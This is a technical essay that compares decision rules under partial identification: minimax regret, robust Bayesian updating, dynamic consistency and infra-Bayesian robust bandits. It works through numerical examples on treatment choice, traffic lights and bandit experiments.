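In 2021 the econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa proposed avoiding this by keeping a single prior for φ and combining it with every possible conditional prior for Δ given φ. The data revise the prior for φ as usual, and the planner takes no position on the conditional prior, which the data cannot revise. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes how this simplifies the choice. For each value of φ, the planner finds each option's largest regret over the identified set. The planner then averages these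 regrets over the posterior for φ and picks the option with the lowest average.

With unlimited data, the posterior for φ concentrates on the true value, leaving only the worst case over the identified set to consider. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) reports Giacomini and Kitagawa's proof that the range of posterior means converges to the identified set, or to the smallest interval around it if the set has gaps. If the contrast lies between −0.2 and 0.6, a robust Bayesian who uses regret therefore gives the innovation to 75% of the population, the same share as under Manski's formula. In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) apply the same idea to choices among a few distinct options, such as treatments or prices. Their rules minimise the largest risk or regret over the identified set, given what the data reveal about φ.

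A planner with some confidence in a particular prior can also use a smaller set of priors. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* considers all priors close to a benchmark. In a related method, the planner puts weight 1 − ε on a benchmark prior and the remaining ε on the worst case within the identified set.

The optimist and the sceptic could each use this method to allow for the chance that their prior is wrong, with ε as the weight on that chance. Raising the treated share above 75% lowers the optimist's expected regret under the benchmark at a rate of 0.2 but raises the worst-case regret at the same rate. The optimist therefore treats everyone if ε is below one half and 75% of the population if it is above. For the sceptic, treating more people raises expected regret under the benchmark at a rate of only 0.04, and up to a share of 75% it lowers the worst-case regret at a rate of 0.6. The sceptic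 therefore treats no one if ε is below 1/16 and 75% of the population if it is above. If both set ε above one half, they choose the same share without any new data.

If they used maximin instead of minimax regret and the status quo were known, they would agree to treat no one. Using a set of priors therefore still requires someone to choose a decision rule. Someone must also choose ε, which cannot be revised from the data either.

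### Choosing a plan and choosing an action

A single-prior Bayesian reaches the same decision whether they pick the best plan before seeing the data or the best action afterwards, but a robust Bayesian may not. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows when the two procedures differ for a planner who uses regret.

Their simplest model is the country example with a single estimate, where the effect at home is within k of the effect elsewhere. The planner believes the effect elsewhere is either m or −m, with equal probability, and assigns no probabilities to the effect at home. Suppose m is 0.2 and k is 0.4. The effect at home then lies between −0.2 and 0.6 if the effect elsewhere is 0.2, and between −0.6 and 0.2 if the effect elsewhere is −0.2.

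Consider a planner who waits for the estimate, and suppose it is positive. The probability that the effect elsewhere is 0.2 is now some number q above one half. If the planner treats a share d, the average of the worst-case regrets is

q · max[0.6(1 − d), 0.2d] + (1 − q) · max[0.2(1 − d), 0.6d]

As d rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the first part falls at a rate of 0.6q and the second rises at a rate of 0.6(1 − q). Since q is the larger weight, the planner raises d to 0.75 and stops there, because both parts rise beyond that point. The planner therefore chooses 75% whenever the estimate is positive, however small or large it is, and by symmetry 25% whenever it is negative.

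Before the estimate arrives, only the average share treated matters, because the contrast cannot depend on the sample. The ideal plan treats an average of 75% when the effect elsewhere is 0.2. If the standard error is also 0.2, the estimate has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and the 75/25 plan treats only 67% on average. Its largest regret is 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the ideal plan. The planner can compensate for misleading samples by responding more strongly to the sign of the estimate. The table shows the best plan among those that depend only on that sign.

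| Standard error | Share for a positive estimate, planned in advance | Share for a positive estimate, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 75% |

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that if the planner may split the population, the two procedures agree only when knowing the effect elsewhere would also settle which option is better at home. Here that would require k to be no larger than m. If the planner must treat everyone alike, they agree only when

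(m + k) / (2k) ≥ Φ(m/σ)

where σ is the standard error. In the example, this means a standard error of at least 0.30. A larger sample therefore creates a disagreement that a smaller one would not. With a standard error of 0.2, a planner who decides afterwards adopts the policy whenever the estimate is positive, while the best cutoff chosen in advance is about 0.07 above or below zero. The displaced cutoff makes sampling error do the work of a lottery.

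The flat 75% allocation also has a flaw, in that a planner who saw an estimate of 5 would still keep a quarter of the population on the status quo. This happens because the prior rules out any effect elsewhere larger than 0.2. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues chose the two-point prior to keep the mathematics manageable, and they do not recommend either procedure over the other.

### When later choices respect earlier beliefs

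Lim describes the two procedures as games with different rules. If the planner chooses before seeing the data, Nature must commit to one distribution over each identified set, but if the planner chooses afterwards, Nature can pick a different one for each dataset. Lim regards this extra freedom as legitimate caution, since nobody could detect it in the data. But it can also bring in beliefs the planner had ruled out.

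Suppose a policy's effect abroad is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect at home is within 1 of its effect abroad. The planner also believes that the effect at home is zero on average. If the mean effect at home is −t when the effect abroad is −2, it must be t when the effect abroad is 2, where t is between 1 and 3. A study will indicate whether the effect abroad is −2 or 2, and it is right 90% of the time.

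Approving the policy regardless of the study has an expected value of zero under every prior in the planner's set. If the planner values the same approval after seeing the study's result, its expected value is −0.8t after bad news, which is −2.4 in the worst case (t = 3), and 0.8t after good news, which is 0.8 in the worst case (t = 1). The two results are equally likely, so these worst cases average −0.8. A planner who was indifferent between approving and rejecting the policy now prefers to reject it. A perfectly accurate study would lower the value further, to −1.

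No prior in the original set supports this pessimism. It combines a large harm in the bad case with a small benefit in the good case, which contradicts the belief that the effect is zero on average. Under either procedure, a planner who could respond to the study would approve after good news and reject after bad news, so the procedures differ only in how they value a commitment to one policy.

Lim proves exactly when this can happen. Suppose that the set of states is closed and bounded, that the set of priors is closed and convex, and that every prior in it gives the data the same probabilities. Take one posterior from the updated set for each possible dataset, and average them using those probabilities. The averages obtained in this way make up the original set of priors, no more and no less, if and only if that set has what Lim calls partially identified ambiguity. This requires three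 things:

- The planner has a single prior over the reduced-form parameters.
- For each value of those parameters, the planner has a closed, convex set of distributions over the identified set.
- The set of priors contains every way of combining one distribution from each of these sets with the single prior, and nothing else.

The zero-mean belief violates the last condition because it ties the distribution in the good case to the one in the bad case. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set satisfies all three, and so does the ε method if the benchmark and the worst cases share the same prior for φ. The set of all priors within some distance of a complete benchmark prior generally fails, because those priors disagree about φ.

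Lim concludes that a planner should choose after seeing the data only under partially identified ambiguity. In that case, a more informative study is never worth less to the planner than a less informative one, as for an ordinary Bayesian. The priors in the example with 75% and 87% satisfy this condition, yet the two procedures still give different shares. The condition also excludes some reasonable beliefs. A planner may have good evidence that studies abroad are right on average without knowing how far off any one of them is, and Lim's condition would forbid using that evidence in this way.

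### Plans that planners would abandon

A planner who uses plain minimax regret has no prior to update, so it is less clear what it would mean to follow the plan after seeing the data. Lim and Park call a criterion dynamically consistent if the planner still finds the planned action optimal after seeing the data. A minimax-regret plan is a best response to Nature's best strategy, which statisticians call a least favourable prior. Lim and Park use this fact to prove that the planned action maximises expected welfare under the prior's posterior, for every dataset except some that have probability zero under the prior. A planner who follows the plan therefore acts as if they believed that posterior, and Lim and Park ask whether any sensible person would believe it.

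Their first example has no permanent ambiguity. A trial assigns treatment by coin toss, and each outcome is a success or a failure. The minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by its number of successes minus half its number of patients, then selects the treatment with the higher score. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients succeed on the status quo and 99 of 100 on the innovation. The scores are 50 and 49, so the rule selects the status quo, even though its success rate is 55% and the innovation's is 99%. Under every least favourable prior, the true rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, whereas the estimated difference is 44 points with a standard error of about 2.

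A fair coin would practically never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, so a planner might accept a rule that decides badly in such a sample. But Lim and Park find milder cases in data from a real experiment in Saudi Arabia. Researchers told some men how many others supported women working outside the home, then recorded whether each man in the experiment signed his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. Giving the information scores −8 and withholding it scores −7, so the rule withholds it. The rule withholds the information in 18 subgroups where a conventional test would find a benefit, 2 at the 5% significance level and 16 at the 10% level.

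Permanent ambiguity produces the same conflict. Suppose two studies each estimate a policy's effect with a standard error of 1. The effect at home can differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population and by up to 1 from the effect in the second's. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study and adopts the policy only if the second estimate is at least zero, so it rejects the policy if the estimates are 5 and −0.05. Yet the first study alone gives a cautious lower limit of 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04 for the effect at home, and the state that fits both estimates best has an effect of about 2. The planner could justify the rejection only by treating the first estimate as a fluke, nearly two standard errors above the largest value that any least favourable prior allows.

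Lim and Park propose two criteria that avoid these reversals. The planner has probabilities for the data but not necessarily for the states. The planner also specifies a set Q(z) of beliefs to use if dataset z occurs, such as a set of posteriors or all distributions over a confidence region. For each dataset, the planner finds the worst-case welfare or regret over Q(z), and then averages over the datasets. The best plan takes the best action for each dataset separately, so the planner never has a reason to abandon it.

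They also show which principles lead to these criteria when there are finitely many possible datasets and states. The welfare version requires the planner's preferences to satisfy three axioms. First, when payoffs depend only on the data, the planner maximises expected utility and gives every dataset a positive probability. Second, the comparison of two plans that differ only if dataset z occurs does not depend on what both would do under other datasets. Third, once z has occurred, the planner ranks options by their worst expected utility over some set of beliefs. Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they have the welfare form, and they then uniquely determine the probabilities and every Q(z).

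A parallel theorem for minimax regret describes choices from menus instead of a fixed ranking, because adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others. The axioms combine seven conditions from Stoye's earlier work with two new ones. When payoffs depend only on the data, adding options must not reverse earlier choices, and choices for one dataset must not depend on what the plans do for others.

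Lim and Park apply the regret version to the Saudi subgroups by treating each confidence interval as the true range, an approach Manski had already formalised. The planner then provides the information in every subgroup where its estimated effect is positive, including all those where the conventional test finds a benefit.

But consistency alone is a weak requirement. Both criteria are consistent by construction, whatever sets Q(z) the planner chooses. The optimist and the sceptic, each with a Q(z) that contains a single posterior, are also consistent but recommend opposite policies. A planner who can commit to a published plan may also prefer advance planning for its lower average regret. A health agency that can overrule its approval rule after seeing a trial has less reason to choose a rule for its average performance, because it will not follow the rule in samples where the prescribed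 action looks wrong.

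## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses with a part that is never learned

Infra-Bayesianism divides uncertainty much as Giacomini and Kitagawa's method does. The agent has probabilities for what data can settle and a set of distributions for the rest. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, who introduced the theory in 2020, started from a different problem, which is that an agent is smaller than the world it has to learn about.

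### Why the hypotheses are incomplete

The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is a complete and correct description of its environment. An agent in the physical world cannot count on this because it cannot simulate a universe that contains it, which is the reason behind Kosoy's objection to Solomonoff induction. Without a true hypothesis, a Bayesian agent may become confident in one that leads to bad decisions.

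The difficulty also arises in small worlds that contain more than one learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine Alice and Bob playing a known game, each assuming the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may be too complicated to belong to it. If Alice uses such a strategy, none of Bob's hypotheses describes it.

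An infra-Bayesian hypothesis avoids this by describing only part of the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it may react to its past behaviour in ways it cannot predict. A useful hypothesis can be exact about the objects and leave the people's behaviour open within some limits.

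### Two layers of uncertainty

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits. The bits in even positions come from a coin of unknown bias, and the agent knows nothing about the bits in odd positions. Each hypothesis fixes a value θ for the chance that an even-position bit is 1. It allows every probability distribution over sequences in which each even-position bit has that chance regardless of the earlier bits. These distributions form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions used in place of a single one.

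The agent has a prior over θ but no probabilities within each credal set. A policy's value is therefore an average of worst cases:

value of policy = Σ prior(h) · [min over P in h of the expected reward under P]

Learning changes the weights in this average. If the agent starts with equal weights on θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, and 68 of the first 100 even bits are 1, the odds in favour of 0.7 become nearly 700 to 1. The value of a ticket that pays 1 if the next even bit is 1 rises from 0.6 to almost 0.7.

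No data affect the minimum inside the brackets. A ticket that pays 1 if the next odd-numbered bit is 1 has a worst case of zero, and so does a ticket that pays 1 if that bit is 0. Both worst cases stay at zero even if the first thousand odd-numbered bits are all 1. Together, the two tickets have a worst case of 1 because one of them must pay.

Kosoy concludes that, under the theory, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "unknowable" and uses the prior for whatever it can learn. She chooses maximin within each hypothesis because it supports a guarantee. If the environment satisfies a hypothesis that the agent can learn, in the long run the agent earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees.

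What counts as unknowable depends on the agent's hypotheses. Suppose another program produces the odd bits and favours 1. An agent with only the hypotheses above would never pay anything for a ticket on 1, however long the pattern lasted. Its designer could add a hypothesis that each odd bit has at least a 60% chance of being 1, whatever came before. Several hypotheses can then be true at once, because a vague hypothesis remains true when a more precise one is also true. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones. The agent can profit from a helpful environment, but only through patterns that its hypotheses describe.

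### One round of a robust bandit

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome each time. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of outcomes. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), instead gives each arm a fixed credal set. Later papers call this a robust bandit.

The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward r(x, y) for outcome y under arm x, and a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. One of them, h*, is true, but the learner does not know which. A round then has four steps:

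- The learner picks an arm x.
- An adversary, who sees the choice, picks any distribution P from h*(x).
- Chance draws an outcome y from P, and the learner sees it.
- The learner receives r(x, y).

The adversary may use the whole history and follow no stable pattern. Kosoy treats it mainly as a metaphor for the parts of the real world that are too hard to model.

An arm's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. V* is the highest guaranteed value that any arm offers under the true hypothesis:

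V* = max over x of [min over P in h*(x) of the expected value of r(x, y)]

Regret over T rounds compares the learner with someone who knows h* but not what the adversary will do:

regret = T · V* − expected total reward

Kosoy illustrates the setting with a city that sets its traffic lights each morning. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road are constant. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable because it depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The city wants to minimise drivers' total waiting time.

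Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 800 leisure trips and 400 crossing trips a day. Each light has a one-minute cycle and must be red for 6 to 54 seconds of it. A driver whose light is red for a share b of the cycle waits b²/2 minutes on average. The table compares two settings.

| Red time for leisure drivers | Wait if all go to the beach | Wait if all go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
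| 30 seconds at both crossings | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 20 seconds on the beach road, 54 on the cinema road | 135 minutes | 415 minutes |

Equal lights give the best guarantee, so V* is −200. If everybody goes to the beach all summer, a city with equal lights has zero regret against this guaranteed value, even though its drivers wait 65 minutes a day longer than they would have under the best setting for that traffic. Regret against the true state would include those 65 minutes.

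Kosoy describes this weaker standard as a tradeoff for making weaker assumptions. A stricter standard would compare the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. But Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, when actions have lasting effects, some environments force any learner's regret under that standard to grow exponentially with episode length. This result does not apply to regret measured against the guaranteed value.

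Under the weaker standard, a city still accumulates regret if it fails to learn what is constant. If the crossing road carries only 100 trips a day, the best wait the city can guarantee is 80 minutes, which it achieves by giving leisure drivers 12 seconds of red. If it kept both lights at 30 seconds, drivers would wait 125 minutes, and its regret would grow by 45 minutes every day.

### What the learner can leave unlearned

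A learner can have low regret without identifying the true hypothesis. Suppose everybody has gone to the beach so far, and the city also considers hypotheses in which each road has its own constant average. The records then fit both the hypothesis that the beach road always has 800 trips and the cinema road none, and the hypothesis that the two roads have 800 trips in total, split in any way. More of the same traffic will not show which hypothesis is true.

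The city can act on the account with the better guarantee, a wait of 135 minutes, and set the lights accordingly. If the drivers keep going to the beach, the wait stays well below 200 minutes, and the city loses nothing by never learning that they could have switched. If they switch to the cinema, the wait jumps to 415 minutes. The city then has evidence against that account and changes the lights.

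This learner assumes the worst case within each hypothesis but chooses between hypotheses optimistically. This kind of optimism is standard in bandit algorithms, because the learner either gets the good outcome it expected or gets evidence that corrects its guess. In their version of the problem, Kosoy and Pathak describe the true hypothesis by the directions in which average outcomes can vary. An adversary can keep some of these directions hidden by never using them, but then it can't use them to harm the learner.

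In their simplest algorithm, the learner keeps an ellipsoid representing its current guess at which combinations of arm and average outcome are possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case within that guess, plays it for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. In every full block without an enlargement, the average reward falls short of V* by at most about 1/√n.

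Ignoring logarithms, enlargements add about n to the regret in total, and the remaining blocks add about T/√n. These are equal when n is T^(2/3), so regret is of order T^(2/3). The learner wastes time by finishing every block even after the outcomes are clearly inconsistent with its guess. A better version checks after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which brings regret down to order √T. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

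### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

When regret is of order √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, becoming ten times smaller over a hundred times as many rounds. No learner can guarantee regret of lower order than √T on ordinary linear bandits, in which the mean reward is a linear function of the arm, and these are a special case of robust linear bandits. Research has therefore focused on which hypothesis classes allow √T regret, how large the constants are, and how much computation the learner needs.

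Kosoy proved a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, for hypotheses that consist of linear equations on the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 800". The bound can hold even with infinitely many arms. Where a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The constant depends on the number of unknown parameters and on the angle at which the credal sets meet the edge of the outcome space. If a credal set meets the edge at a very small angle, a tiny error in the equation causes a large error in which outcomes are considered possible. Kosoy showed that some dependence on this angle is unavoidable.

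Equations matter because inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one of Kosoy's examples, each arm is a direction in D-dimensional space, and the hypotheses approach one-sided limits on the average outcome. Regret can then grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.8 in 11 dimensions and T^0.9 in 21. Partial identification usually produces inequalities, such as that a welfare contrast lies between −0.2 and 0.6. A learner that had to learn such bounds for a large family of policies could be very slow. This problem disappears with a few separate arms, because Exp3, an algorithm for adversarial bandits, achieves √T regret without learning any credal sets.

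Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to a much wider range of problems. A credal set does not assign the data a single probability, so ordinary Bayes' rule cannot compare hypotheses. Their algorithm instead uses a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray from the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep winning, so the forecasts must stay close to the credal set of every true hypothesis. Another bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than forecast, which prevents the reward forecasts from being persistently too high.

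The market learns quickly. With 1,000 hypotheses, its total squared error stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds it runs, and with a million, it stays below about 19. In robust linear bandits, the new method reduced the constant's dependence on the number of parameters, Z, from Z² to Z. The method also covers reinforcement learning, in which actions change the situation the agent faces next. Each "arm" is then a complete policy for one episode, and the method reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T when the numbers of states and actions are finite. But Appel and Kosoy did not show how to run the method in a reasonable time.

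Kosoy and Pathak addressed that problem in October 2026. Their learner has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time polynomial in T and the problem size. It requires the arms and the outcomes each to fill a ball, the reward to be linear, and each hypothesis to be a set of linear equations whose solution set is never close to tangent to the boundary of the outcome ball. According to the paper's disclosure, GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T using Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

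Small changes to these conditions make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the equations may depend on the arm in a more complicated way. In these cases, even planning (finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known) is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

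The simplex result excludes many practical problems. Kosoy's thesis considers a doctor who adjusts the doses of several medicines each month. The patient may have any combination of three symptoms, one of which follows no known pattern. Probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as these eight combinations, form a simplex. The 2024 theorem gives the doctor a √T bound, but the 2026 algorithm does not cover this case. The problem may still be tractable, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a family.

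### Updating with a measure and an offset

A planner who updates every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule and then applies maximin may abandon a plan that looked best beforehand. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this with a different update, in which each member of the set becomes a pair consisting of a measure (a probability distribution multiplied by a weight) and a number called the offset. A policy's value under a pair is its expected reward under the distribution, multiplied by the weight, plus the offset. The agent still chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

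When an observation arrives, the pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to what fits the observation, b + the value m gave to everything else)

The measure keeps its reduced weight instead of being rescaled to a total of 1. The offset stores the reward the agent would have expected in the branches that did not happen. To calculate this reward, the agent has to know what it would have done in those branches.

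Suppose a machine has a warning light. If the light stays off, the operator earns 1. If it comes on, the operator can shut the machine down and earn 0.4, or keep it running. The credal set has two extreme members. Under A, the light comes on half the time and is a false alarm, so keeping the machine running earns 1. Under B, the light comes on 1% of the time, and when it does the machine is failing, so keeping it running earns 0.

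After the light comes on, the pair for A has weight 0.5 and offset 0.5, and the pair for B has weight 0.01 and offset 0.99.

| Action | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shut down | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 = 0.994 | 0.70 |

The operator keeps the machine running. The figures in the last column are also the values of the two plans before the light came on, so the operator has no reason to switch plans. With ordinary updating, both distributions would return to full weight. The worst case would then be 0 for keeping the machine running and 0.4 for shutting it down, so the operator would abandon the original plan.

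The reduced weights also make the update sensitive to evidence. The light was 50 times more likely under A than under B, so B's weight is now small and the choice of action has little effect on B's total. If the update kept the weights but discarded the offsets, B would have the lowest totals and would determine the choice, even though the evidence favors A.

After each update, the agent rescales the pairs so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Here A becomes an ordinary probability distribution with no offset, and B has weight 0.02 and offset 0.98. The rescaling is the same for every action, so it doesn't change their ranking. If the set contains only one pair, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

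The drawback of consistency is that a decision can depend on what the operator would have earned in a situation that did not occur. If the operator would have earned 0 with the light off, both offsets are zero. Keeping the machine running then has a worst case of 0 and shutting it down has one of 0.004, so the operator shuts it down. The decision changes even though the light provides the same evidence as before and the remaining choices have the same consequences. Lim and Park's criteria rule out this dependence because a planner who uses them evaluates each dataset separately. An infra-Bayesian agent accepts it in order to follow the plan with the best overall guarantee.

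### A first implementation

The workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presents an agent that uses this update. The agent stores only the extreme pairs, just as a polygon can be stored as a list of its corners. The update never creates new extreme pairs, so the list does not grow. As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single pair and ran it alongside a Bayesian agent on four ordinary two-armed bandits. The two agents behaved identically.

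They then tested a bandit whose reward probabilities could change every round. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its expected reward can fall at most 0.3 below that of the better arm in any round, whereas an agent that always picks the first arm can fall 0.5 below. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single corner of the range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm.

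The main experiment adds a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. A safe world has only these rewards, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. Some choose greedily, taking the arm with the highest expected reward, while others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true.

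| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
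| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than a greedy Bayesian whose prior is right. This advantage appears only when the prior is very wrong. The arm that gives more reward in safe worlds has the higher expected reward only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%, so even a Bayesian who considered both kinds of world equally likely would avoid it.

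In mostly safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing that arm in about 99 of 100 rounds. The agent uses what it learns about the arms to avoid the one that gives more reward.

These figures measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The regret bounds for robust bandits use the guaranteed value instead. With safe and risky worlds both in the credal set, the guaranteed value is 0.3 per round, and the agent earns about that much in a safe world, so its regret there would be close to zero by that standard.

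The experiment also applies the worst case to something an agent could in principle learn. Each world stays safe or risky for the whole run, so pulling the higher-reward arm often enough would reveal which it is. Caution may still be wise, because one catastrophe loses 1,000 and the most an agent can gain over 100 rounds is 40. But a Bayesian could also conclude from those figures that the information isn't worth the risk.

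The implementation handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and no state, meaning that one round's choice does not change the next round's situation. Aryal and colleagues also report that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a safe world, an agent that permanently stops trying the better-paying arm loses 0.4 in every later round.

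## One decision problem under both approaches

An infra-Bayesian agent can face the same treatment problem as Manski's planner. Suppose that the welfare of the status quo is known and that the innovation would change welfare by between −0.2 and 0.6. The agent keeps everyone on the status quo because it maximizes worst-case welfare, while the planner gives the innovation to 75% of the population because that minimizes maximum regret.

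### Translating between the two

In Manski's framework, the planner can learn the reduced-form parameters φ from unlimited data, and φ determines the identified set. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent can learn which hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis determines the credal set. The natural translation, which is an interpretation and not an established theorem, pairs φ with the hypothesis and the identified set with the credal set. For example, if the planner treats a share d, the credal set contains every distribution of outcomes whose mean is between W₀ − 0.2d and W₀ + 0.6d.

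A similar construction exists in partial monitoring, the study of repeated games in which a learner sees signals that may not reveal its own losses. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) analyses a benchmark that Rustichini proposed in 1999. The benchmark groups all the opponent's strategies that would produce the same distribution of signals whatever the learner did. Each group is in effect an identified set, and the benchmark is the best result the learner can guarantee across the group.

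The translation is imperfect because an unidentified treatment effect is usually one fixed number, while Appel and Kosoy let the infra-Bayesian adversary choose again every round. For the traffic-light problem, Kosoy suggests putting parameters that stay roughly constant into the hypothesis and those that change unpredictably into the credal set. A fixed treatment effect would therefore belong in the hypothesis, with a separate hypothesis for every value from −0.2 to 0.6.

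If nobody could observe the contrast, the agent could never learn which of these hypotheses was true and would have to rely on its prior weights, as an ordinary Bayesian does. Regret would also change meaning, because when a hypothesis contains only one contrast, its guaranteed value is the best value in that state, and regret against the guaranteed value becomes regret against the true state. The two kinds of regret therefore differ only in how they group the states.

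The frameworks also differ in what the decision maker sees. The learner in a robust bandit sees every outcome, so a fixed contrast would not stay ambiguous for long once a random sample of people had received the innovation. The ambiguity can be permanent in two cases:

- The contrast is hidden. It is a fixed number, but nobody ever observes how the innovation affects welfare.
- The contrast is changing. The planner observes it for each cohort after treatment, but it may take any value in the range for the next cohort.

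### A hundred cohorts

Let the status quo's welfare be zero, so a cohort with contrast Δ gains d · Δ when a share d receives the innovation. The best guaranteed value is also zero, because treating anyone risks a loss. The table gives totals for 100 cohorts if the contrast is at the same end of its range in every cohort.

| Plan | Contrast | Total welfare | Regret against the guaranteed value | Regret against the true state |
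|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo for everyone | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Status quo for everyone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 75% on the innovation | −0.2 | −15 | 15 | 15 |
| 75% on the innovation | 0.6 | 45 | −45 | 15 |

The maximin plan never falls below the guaranteed value, but it can lose 0.6 per cohort relative to the best plan for the true state. The 75% split limits that loss to 0.15 per cohort, but it can fall 0.15 per cohort below the guaranteed value. The maximin plan's loss and the split's shortfall both grow in proportion to the number of cohorts, T.

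The infra-Bayesian test is less demanding than the test of regret against the true state. Keeping the status quo passes the first perfectly, but when the contrast is hidden, no plan can guarantee regret below 0.15T on the second. The planner receives the same data whether the contrast is −0.2 or 0.6, so any plan treats the same average share in both cases, and every share has a maximum regret of at least 0.15 per cohort. Manski describes identification analysis as placing a limit on how well any decision rule can perform with finite data, and here that limit is 0.15 per cohort. The 75% split reaches it, while the maximin plan's regret can be four times as large.

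In the last row of the table, the innovation works and the split earns 45 more than the guaranteed value. This gain doesn't offset the failure in the row above, because the infra-Bayesian test counts only a plan's worst case.

### The best fixed choice in hindsight

Online learning often uses a third benchmark, the total that the best single choice would have earned if repeated every round. Welfare is linear in d, so in the treatment problem that choice is either to treat everyone or to treat no one. If the contrast alternates between 0.6 and −0.2 for 100 cohorts, treating everyone every time earns 20. Someone who knew each cohort's contrast in advance would earn 30, and the guaranteed value is zero.

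The hindsight benchmark is at least the guaranteed value here, because keeping the status quo is one of the fixed choices. It is at most the total for someone who knows every contrast, and it equals that total when the contrast is fixed.

Whether a learner can approach this benchmark depends on the feedback. Lattimore reports that in finite partial-monitoring games, the smallest achievable regret in hindsight over T rounds is zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T. Researchers call a game "hopeless" if regret must grow like T. One example is a version of matching pennies in which the learner loses a point whenever its penny matches the opponent's but never sees the opponent's penny or the score. The learner can't distinguish an opponent who always shows heads from one who always shows tails, so no learner can do well against both.

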